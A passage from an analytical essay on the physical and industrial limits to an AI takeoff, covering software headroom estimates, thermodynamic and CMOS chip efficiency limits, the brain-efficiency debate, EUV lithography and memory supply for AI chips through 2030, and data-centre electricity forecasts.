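The weakest assumption, though, is the four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain. Tom Davidson, who worked on the estimate, said in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that it came from asking various people which improvements were possible and how large they guessed the gains would be, after which reviewers checked the answers. One part of the estimate covers improvements that nobody had listed, and Davidson called it "especially ungrounded". He included it because a reviewer pointed out that leaving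 it out would make the estimate too low.

The argument for a takeoff would still hold with fewer than 12 orders of magnitude of headroom. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would remain once AI had automated AI research, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. It gives a 60% chance that AI would fit at least three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten. Even six orders of magnitude would be a slightly larger jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To rule out a large software explosion based on headroom alone, a sceptic would have to show that Forethought's figure is too high by a factor of about a billion.

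### The least energy a computation can use

For chip technology, Forethought counts operations per joule. A chip that draws one watt uses one joule of energy each second. The ultimate limit for ordinary computers comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

*E* = *k* *T* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

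An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

No practical computer will close all of that gap. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer can reach Landauer's minimum only by working infinitely slowly, and that faster computation uses more energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that the logic gates in present chips use between a thousand and a million times the minimum, and that each further order of magnitude is harder to gain. It also estimates that the total gap between AI hardware and the thermodynamic limit is 19 to 20 orders of magnitude. But most of this larger gap exists because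 a language model does about a trillion operations for every token. Better software could reduce that number, so adding the larger gap to Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software would count the same potential improvement twice.

For conventional chips, the best estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard technology for processors. They split the energy of one operation into the part that switches transistors and the part that charges the wires between them:

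energy per operation = *N* × (*Q* + *C* × *L* × *V*²)

*N* is the number of transistors that switch, *Q* the heat each one releases, *C* the capacitance of a unit length of wire (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), *L* the length of wire per transistor, and *V* the voltage. For a 4-bit operation, they put *N* between 30 and 3,000. They put *Q* between about 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used only the minimum would make too many errors. The energy used by the wires is harder to reduce. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed in over a decade. This is the physical basis of Dettmers's premise that moving data takes more and more energy relative to computation.

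"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the ceiling, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The paper cites evidence that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubles about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023.

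Newer chips have barely narrowed the gap. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's Rubin, which is still 190 times below the ceiling. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a 4-bit operation should need only a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, but on Nvidia's chips it needs about a quarter. Most of the recent gain per joule came from shorter numbers, which partly supports Dettmers, but the shortfall shows that using shorter numbers could still save more energy.

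The ceiling doesn't apply to every possible computer, because Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu excluded optical connections, analog circuits, chips that compute inside their own memory, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so escape Landauer's minimum. About four of the six orders of magnitude that Forethought estimates for chip technology therefore depend on machines nobody yet knows how to build at scale. Without those four, software and chip technology together would still have room for 14 orders of magnitude, because software accounts for most of the total.

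### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argued that chips have much less room than this to improve beyond human level, because the brain is already within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit. In that case, building human-level AI would use up most of the possible gains in hardware, and takeoff would be slower. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude short of the limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched people, and AI might fit those two decades of progress into a much shorter time.

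Cannell gives three main reasons to think that the brain's 10 watts are close to the least power its work could require. First, a reliable bit needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy. Second, brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and Cannell treated a wire as a chain of tiny segments, each of which uses energy to pass a bit along. Third, a synapse multiplies signals by moving charged particles, and it takes around 100,000 of them to match the precision of an 8-bit number.

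The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics does not impose any of these energy requirements. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit reliably. It can also multiply digitally, which has a theoretical minimum energy about 19,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for analog multiplication. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell had described engineering limits, which future inventors might get around.

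Cannell answered that the claim had always been only about conventional computers, and that almost nobody was working on reversible ones. A small prize contest about the claim then drew more than 100 comments and had four winners, including DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and Steven Byrnes. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Erdil suggested checking the wiring argument against a real cable, and another contestant did the calculation. A 100-metre coaxial cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while the minimum Cannell had claimed was about 10 femtojoules. The contest's organiser, who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical" of them.

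The cable is a counterexample to Cannell's physical minimum, but it is far too thick to go inside a chip. Cannell's narrower claim, that GPUs were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, is better supported. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated 2.3 orders of magnitude by a different method. Sharma puts the brain's efficiency between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and the limit for conventional chips is almost exactly at the top of that range. Such chips could probably match the brain's efficiency, but they are unlikely to beat it by more than a factor of 100.

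Even so, the brain's efficiency is a weak obstacle to a takeoff, because an AI company can build more chips and buy more power. Running an H100 at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. Cannell replied that producing more chips takes time, and that Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best GPUs a year. But by the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

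Sharma calculates how much computing the world could get by using more energy, without any gain in efficiency. The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If all of it went into computing at 10¹² operations per joule, a realistic figure for today's chips in practice, it would provide 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second, equivalent to two billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. Nobody would use all the world's energy this way, but data centres of every kind used only about 0.24% of it in 2024. The brain's efficiency therefore affects the cost of a large AI population much more than whether one is possible.

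### When software gets ahead of the chips

A distant physical limit doesn't guarantee that enough chips will be available when AI needs them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) separates what AI software could do from what companies have the hardware to run. Its model has thresholds for AGI and for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs much better than AGI on the same tests. In the scenarios with unlimited hardware, software takes 72 years to get from AGI to ASI if AI doesn't help with AI research, but less than half a year if it helps a great deal.

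Burtsev then adds a hardware constraint. Physical headroom is the computing capacity that exists when software first reaches AGI, divided by the capacity AGI needs. With a headroom of 2, the world has twice as much as it needs. ASI needs 100 times as much as AGI, and capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28%. If the world has just enough for AGI, the wait for ASI is

ln 100 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 18 years

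At 2.5× a year, roughly the recent growth rate of AI chip shipments, the same hundredfold increase takes ln 100 ÷ ln 2.5, or about five years. The table applies both growth rates to the three levels of headroom that Burtsev considers.

| Headroom when software reaches AGI | Years until capacity is enough for ASI, at 28% a year | The same, at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
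| 0.75 | 19.6 | 5.3 |

In the scenario Burtsev uses here, AI helps moderately with research and software gets from AGI to ASI in 11.8 years. With a headroom of 8 and growth of 28% a year, the hardware is ready in time. With a headroom of 2, hardware delays ASI by nearly four years. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for AGI, so AGI arrives about a year late and ASI almost eight years late.

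If capacity grows 2.5× a year instead, the hardware needed for ASI is ready well before the software in all three cases. But hardware matters much more in a faster takeoff. If a software explosion led from AGI to ASI in only half a year, then even with capacity growing 2.5× a year and a headroom of 2, companies would wait nearly four more years for enough chips to run the ASI. To avoid any delay, they would need to start with over 60 times the capacity that AGI requires.

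All these numbers are illustrations, as Burtsev says. The most important is the hundredfold requirement, which already accounts for any savings from better algorithms. If Forethought is right about how much software can still improve, AI might find a way to run superintelligence on the hardware that AGI needed, and the delay would disappear.

### Heat and energy limits for the whole planet

Two pairs of writers have recently looked for the limit in the planet itself. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume that energy use grows exponentially and ask when it will reach various ceilings. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If the energy comes from fuels such as coal or deuterium (the heavy hydrogen used in fusion), that heat adds to what the Earth receives from the Sun. At some level of energy use, the planet's surface would reach the boiling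 point of water. The time left is

*t* = *k* ÷ *r*

where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is roughly the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by current use. For the boiling point, *k* is about 10. At 15% a year the planet would get there in 67 years, and at 3% in 333.

The time needed to reach the ceiling grows with the ceiling's logarithm, so its exact height hardly matters. The Sun's entire output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but raising the ceiling to that level would allow only about 133 more years of growth at 15% a year. The date depends largely on the growth rate, which is the least secure part of the calculation. Nachtrieb and Smith took 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand and applied it to all the energy the world uses, but they put AI's share of electricity at only 1.5% in 2024. Sharma gives data centres' total consumption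 that year as 415 terawatt-hours, about 1/420 of world energy use. Starting from that amount would add 40 years to the 67 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith's paper on limits to exponential growth thus relies on an exponential trend continuing for much longer than METR's forecasters assume. Growth of 15% a year for 67 years would multiply energy use by more than 20,000. AI's electricity demand had grown at that rate for only five years, and by the simple version of Scott Alexander's rule, a five-year-old trend has about a 7% chance of lasting another 67. Nachtrieb and Smith also list several factors that could slow AI's growth first, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data.

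Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, similarly predict that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. They don't calculate a ceiling in that paper, but their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), gives a countdown of 6.5 years until warming passes 1.5°C. They estimate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it warms by the remaining 0.3°C, and it is currently gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

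AI has almost no effect on this countdown. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because of greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's own waste heat "currently a minor factor". The electricity that data centres used in 2024 equals less than 0.01% of the heat the Earth gains in a year. Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway scenario in which AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five, AI would have to start immediately releasing, on average, about ten times as much heat as the world's present energy use. Data-centre builders would run out of chips and power stations long before AI could release that much heat.

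The planetary figures do expose a weakness in Forethought's estimate for chip production. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could provide 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, which brings the total increase to a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. But sunlight brings the Earth only about 8,600 times as much energy as the world uses, so that much solar power would take more than a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar power does avoid most of the extra heat, as Zhu and Zhu point out, because it redirects energy that the Earth would have received anyway, but people, farms and forests need the same sunlight. While a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity is imaginable within the present economy, a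 3,000-fold increase in energy is not. Forethought deliberately ignored human constraints to find the physical limit.

### Slowing down long before the limit

The best reply to the takeoff argument accepts that the limits are distant but denies that growth will continue until it reaches them. Forethought concedes that diminishing returns, regulation or other factors could slow progress much earlier. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss the case in which AI research speeds itself up so much that the growth rate keeps rising. In theory, such growth becomes infinite in a finite time, but they note that friction in real systems usually slows growth well before that, producing an S-curve. They say nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research, and they don't rule out further acceleration first.

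When growth starts to slow depends on the shape of the curve as well as the height of the ceiling. Suppose better software could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, as Forethought estimates, and has already raised it by six. On a logistic curve, effective compute would be at a millionth of its ceiling and still growing at almost its original percentage rate.

Burtsev uses a different curve, in which the productivity of research falls with the share of the distance already covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

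research productivity = (1 − *x*/*X*)²

Here *x* is the progress so far and *X* is the total possible. After six of the 12 possible orders of magnitude, productivity has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, and after nine it has fallen to a sixteenth. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but on Burtsev's curve the slowdown begins almost immediately.

AI's contribution to research could outweigh this decline for a time. Burtsev compares how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. Gains build on one another while the first effect is larger, then fade once the second overtakes it. In this model, a takeoff can begin and then end well short of the ceiling. A new idea, such as a better architecture, can raise the ceiling and start another takeoff.

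Nobody has measured either effect well enough to show which curve is more accurate. Burtsev assumed an exponent of 2, but an exponent of 1 would leave productivity at half its starting value after six orders of magnitude. Laboratories could estimate both effects by recording how much each new model speeds up work on its successor. These records would give evidence about a takeoff within a few generations of models, whereas better estimates of the ultimate limits would reveal little about its speed.

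## How many AI chips can be made by 2030

The supply of AI chips in 2030 depends on machines that chipmakers already own or will order in the next few years, however distant the ultimate limits of computing are. Patel gives the most detailed public estimate in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026. He expects the supply of EUV tools to become the binding constraint on AI by 2028 or 2029. His figures imply a ceiling of about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year at the end of the decade.

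Patel has a commercial interest in the subject, because his firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip factories, tools and data centres. About 60% of its revenue comes from the AI and chip industries and 40% from hedge funds, which can profit from learning of a shortage before other investors. But his calculation uses so few numbers that outsiders can check most of it.

### From EUV passes to gigawatts

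A chip factory builds the circuits on a wafer in layers. For the finest layers, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and an EUV tool projects a pattern onto the coating from a mask, which works like a stencil. One exposure of a whole wafer is called an EUV pass. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process has about 70 patterned layers, and about 20 of them need EUV.

By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of these wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers alone need

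55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes

and Patel puts the total at about 2 million. He doesn't say how many passes a memory wafer takes, but the other 900,000 passes spread over 176,000 wafers come to about five each. Memory therefore accounts for nearly half of the EUV work, even though each memory wafer needs much less of it.

An EUV tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so in a year it can do

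75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Two million passes then take 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 tools. He expected ASML to make 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which adds up to between 680 and 730. Taking 700 as the total gives

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

Sam Altman wants OpenAI to be adding a gigawatt of computing capacity a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. OpenAI could do that with about a quarter of total AI chip production.

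Independent data roughly support the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers for the chips of 2025, and that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of them, or 400,000. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips it tracked as of January 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts. If about half of that capacity was added in 2025, each gigawatt took 75,000–80,000 logic wafers, compared with Patel's 61,000. The gap would be smaller if both counted power the same way, because Patel counts the power of whole servers and Epoch AI counts only the chips.

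### How firm the ceiling is

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's calculation | 200 |
| Tools delivered during 2030 arrive too late to help | about 170 |
| ASML makes 65 tools in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year after that | about 215 |
| ASML increases its output by 30% every year until 2030 | about 245 |
| Each tool handles 50% more wafers an hour | 300 |
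| AI gets half of the tools | 100 |
| AI gets a quarter of the tools | 50 |
| ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028, each tool is 50% faster, and AI gets half | about 160 |

The number of new tools affects the ceiling least, because they add to a large existing stock. If ASML increased its output by 30% every year, it would make about 185 tools in 2030, nearly twice what Patel expected, but the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter.

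This makes the calculation more robust, because Patel's forecast of ASML's output soon proved too low. He had said that even with very aggressive expansion, ASML would make only slightly more than 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML (2026) said it would make around 65 of its standard EUV tools in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027. It was also looking into adding another 30% for 2028, which would mean 110 tools that year according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. ASML could therefore reach Patel's end-of-decade figure about two years early.

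Throughput has a larger effect, since better light sources and upgrades can speed up tools already in use. Patel left these improvements out to keep the calculation simple, although he says the capabilities of EUV tools have more than doubled. The 50% in the table is only an illustration.

The largest uncertainty is AI's share of EUV tools. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too, and Patel says that AI won't get every tool. At 200 gigawatts a year, AI would use about 12 million advanced logic wafers, 3.6 times as many as the world made in 2025. It would also need 34 million memory wafers, or 2.8 million a month. Patel says memory makers may reach a million wafers a month. If he means each of the three big ones, AI would need nearly everything they made.

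Those wafers also require factories. According to an analyst's note quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, TSMC's capital spending is expected to be $56–60 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. Even with that rapid growth, the world could have enough EUV tools for 200 gigawatts but too few factories to house them, because new factories take years to build.

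Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of how many chips can be made. AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre. Patel says that engineers could double this with better cooling but might get only 20% more performance. The same wafers would then draw twice the power, raising the ceiling to about 400 gigawatts but computing capacity by only 20%. Forecasts in gigawatts are therefore comparable only if they assume similar chips.

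All these figures assume that TSMC's factories in Taiwan keep running. Patel thinks that if they stopped, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 or 20 gigawatts of chips a year. He expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030 but not to make many of them.

### The growth that the ceiling allows

How fast AI can grow before it reaches this ceiling depends on how much capacity the world is adding now. Patel first says that America will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, and later gives the current rate as "20 or 30". He also says that more than 70% of AI data centres are in America, so 20 gigawatts there would mean nearly 30 worldwide. Going from 20 gigawatts a year to 200 in four years takes growth of

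(200 ÷ 20)^(1/4) ≈ 1.8× a year

and starting from 30 it takes about 1.6×.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures sales in computing power instead of watts. It converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many 8-bit operations the chip can do per second. On this measure, new capacity has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 2.5× in computing power is therefore about 1.8× in gigawatts.

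| AI's share of EUV tools in 2030 | Growth in gigawatts added, 2026–2030 | Growth in computing power added |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6–1.8× a year | 2.2–2.5× a year |
| Half | 1.4–1.5× | 1.9–2.1× |
| A quarter | 1.1–1.3× | 1.6–1.8× |

Even if every EUV tool in the world made AI chips, growth could only just continue at the recent rate until 2030. With half the tools, it would slow to about 2× a year. The result depends on how fast chips become more efficient, and the assumed 40% a year may be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year while their power needs doubled, so their efficiency rose only 25% a year. At 25%, the growth in the top row falls to 2.0–2.2×.

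Sales don't yet show a clear slowdown. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's recorded sales by July 2026. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The index of agent capacity accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which peak arithmetic ignores. A limit on the number of wafers is therefore a looser limit on useful work.

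Most of the growth before 2030 would come from taking tools away from other uses. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, adding 25 gigawatts a year takes about 88 tools, a quarter of the roughly 345 that Patel's figures imply for the end of 2026. Reaching 200 gigawatts a year would be an eightfold increase, with a factor of two coming from growth in the stock of tools and a factor of four from AI's rising share of them.

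AI can only increase its share until it has all the tools. Once it does, new tools and better chips are the only sources of growth left. ASML making 110 tools a year would enlarge a stock of about 750 by 15%, and with 40% better efficiency, computing power would grow

1.15 × 1.4 ≈ 1.6× a year

That is close to the 1.55× that Nesov and his commenter estimated from company finances and chip production. If ASML instead kept increasing its output by 30% a year, the stock of tools would eventually grow by 30% a year too, and computing power would grow by about 1.8× a year. Either rate would be a large slowdown from 2.5×, but the slowdown would begin around 2030, and the computing power sold each year would still grow at least tenfold within five years.

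### What ran short in 2025

Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the packaging and memory in 2025 but little of the advanced logic, so EUV tools did not limit AI chip production that year. It divided each company's chip revenue by estimated prices, then used the chips' specifications to calculate the wafers, packaging and memory they required. It counted supplies from the months when factories made the parts rather than when the finished chips shipped.

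An error in this method could lead to an estimate that four companies use more memory or packaging than the world produces. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, and the estimate exceeded world production in about 5% of them for memory and almost never for packaging. The annual shares are therefore fairly reliable, though Epoch AI is less confident in the quarterly ones.

A share above 90% doesn't prove a shortage, because AI chips are almost the only use for high-bandwidth memory and would take most of it even in a glut. The share also rose in early 2025 partly because Chinese companies had stockpiled memory in late 2024 and new US export controls then largely closed that market, leaving more for American designers. Epoch AI's report that all three makers had effectively sold out by May 2026 is better evidence of a shortage.

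Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for the four designers' chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Memory's share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end, allowing only for uncertainty in memory costs, so the increase looks real. The ranges overlap only if the other costs are also wrong, all in the least favourable direction. But some of the increase came from putting more memory in each chip, so the table doesn't measure how severe the shortage was.

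### Why new memory takes years

The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when prices were low and the makers lost money and stopped building factories. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and they need more memory because a model stores data about everything in the conversation so far. Patel says that memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and that the makers took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes two years, so he expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. More EUV tools would not help much before then because, he says, there is nowhere to put them.

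Until the factories open, AI companies can get more memory mainly by outbidding other buyers. This takes a lot of ordinary memory off the market, because a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of high-bandwidth memory as of ordinary memory. The wafer area used for the 288 gigabytes in one Nvidia B300 could have produced 860–1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 70 to 100 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each.

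This is already making phones more expensive. Patel estimates that the price of ordinary memory has tripled, which adds about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone. Cheap phones are affected more because memory is a larger part of their cost. He projects that worldwide smartphone sales could fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. The forecast is extreme, and it comes from a company that sells forecasts, but even a smaller fall would free up memory for AI.

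AI chips could in principle use ordinary memory, which would give them up to four times as many bits per wafer. The obstacle is bandwidth. A chip connects to its memory along its edges, and Patel compares what fits into about 13 millimetres of edge. A stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 trillion bytes a second

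Ordinary memory has 64 or 128 connections and delivers 64–128 billion bytes a second, 20 to 40 times less than high-bandwidth memory in the same space. Limited memory bandwidth already leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so switching to ordinary memory would waste most of the logic wafers. The switch would suit slow, cheap AI services, but Patel thinks few customers want them.

Three-dimensional memory, which stacks the storage cells vertically, is more promising. It would produce many more bits per EUV pass and so raise the number of AI chips that could be made. But memory makers don't expect it until the end of the decade or the early 2030s, and they would have to re-equip their factories to make it.

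### The bottleneck that keeps moving

The best objection to Patel's ceiling, which his interviewer raised, is that people have for years used the latest bottleneck to argue that AI could not grow past some level, and companies have kept finding ways around it. The bottleneck was first packaging, then electricity and memory. Patel now names factory space as the bottleneck for 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools after that.

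This record deserves some weight, but companies first solved the problems with the quickest solutions. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and Patel says the same of power supply. Solving those problems is weak evidence that money will increase the supply of EUV tools equally fast. Spending hasn't yet relieved the memory shortage. So far it has mostly moved memory from phones to data centres, and that source will eventually run out.

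Patel goes further and says that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. This conflicts with his own forecast of smartphone sales, and with Epoch AI's estimate that 88% of advanced logic went to uses other than AI chips in 2025. His claim is closer to true for the 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips need. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to have about 70% of that capacity by 2027.

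The price of EUV tools is unlikely to hold AI back. The 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses the chips costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only 2–3% more, even if the chipmakers passed on the full increase in a single year.

Building the tools faster is much harder. The light source hits each tiny droplet of tin three times with a laser, and the resulting light bounces off about 18 nearly perfect mirrors. The stages holding the mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity and must align to within about a nanometre. Patel guesses that Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics, has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all highly specialised. ASML also has to take each finished tool apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it,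 which takes months.

Patel thought ASML and its suppliers were expanding too slowly because they did not believe how much demand was coming. He suggested that someone offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools two years later, but doubted that the company would accept. According to Morningstar, customers were making down payments on their orders by July. ASML's chief executive says in *ASML Holding NV* that some wanted to reserve tools for 2029 and 2030. Money and firm orders therefore changed ASML's plans within months.

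However, part of the increase is a one-off. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build a tool from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) says ASML wants to do this without new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it builds the tools. The shorter build time lets the same space produce at most about 40% more:

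22 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 1.4

Starting from 65 tools, that gives about 92. This is enough for the 2027 plan but not for the 110 tools planned for 2028, which will need further savings or more space, and also more mirrors from Zeiss. In October, ASML said its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

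Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by making AI chips with the older 7-nanometre process, which can use earlier lithography tools. Patel's interviewer estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell is only about three times as fast as the 7-nanometre A100 at the same precision. Patel replied that the practical gap is much larger, because large models run on many chips at once and lose speed whenever data travels between them. For example, he said Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation.

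But he also said that Hopper and Blackwell use the same manufacturing process. The example therefore shows the gains possible from better design and networking without better transistors, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to a 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this, and thinks companies may turn to older factories if computing power becomes valuable enough. Chips from those factories would cost more and use more power, but they would add to the 200 gigawatts.

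### When a shortage is a delay and when it is a ceiling

A shortage only delays AI if supply can later grow fast enough to catch up. The length of the delay is then

delay = ln(amount wanted ÷ amount available) ÷ ln(yearly growth of supply)

The analyst quoted by LaPedus estimates that TSMC could get 38 EUV tools in 2027 but wants about 45. If the supply of tools to TSMC grows 30% a year, it will reach 45 a year about eight months later. A forecaster who expected the chips from those tools in 2028 would be wrong by less than a year.

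The same shortage sets a hard limit on chip production until new supply arrives. A memory factory started in December 2026 will open around the end of 2028, so spending more on it cannot increase chip production in 2027. By 2030 the factory will have been running for about a year, and the shortage that prompted it may be over. Claims that memory limits AI should therefore specify the year they apply to.

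The limit that EUV tools place on 2030 chip production is not yet fixed, because ASML and its suppliers can still decide in 2027 and 2028 to build more. ASML must ship a tool by about the end of 2029 for it to contribute much to 2030 production, since the customer needs months to install it and wafers then take months to become finished chips. The extra tools would raise 2030 production only modestly, as the table of assumptions showed, because most of the tools in use by then will be older.

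A shortage can also limit the rate of growth, in which case waiting longer doesn't close the gap. If demand for computing power keeps growing 2.5× a year after AI chip production has all the tools it can get, while supply grows 1.6×, the gap widens every year. After three years, buyers would get about a quarter of the computing power they would have had on the old trend. More spending would raise prices, but chip output could grow only as fast as ASML built more tools or chipmakers got more chips from each one.

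ASML will publish new long-term forecasts on 10 June 2027. If it plans to keep raising output after 2028, the slowdown around 2030 would be milder. AI's share of 3-nanometre and memory production will be at least as informative, because it shows how much more capacity AI could take from other products.

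## Whether electricity and construction can keep up

Many people now expect buildings and electricity to run short before chips do. Like a chip shortage, a power shortage could delay growth in computing or cap it. It could also only raise costs, if developers can get all the electricity they want by paying more. So far it has mostly delayed particular sites.

### How much electricity data centres use

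A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand. In November 2025 the research company Gartner (2025) forecast 980 TWh for 2030, and seven months later Gartner (2026) raised this to over 1,200 TWh.

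The most detailed forecast for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030.

| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 14% |
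| World, Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh (2025) | over 1,200 TWh | 22% |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 22% |

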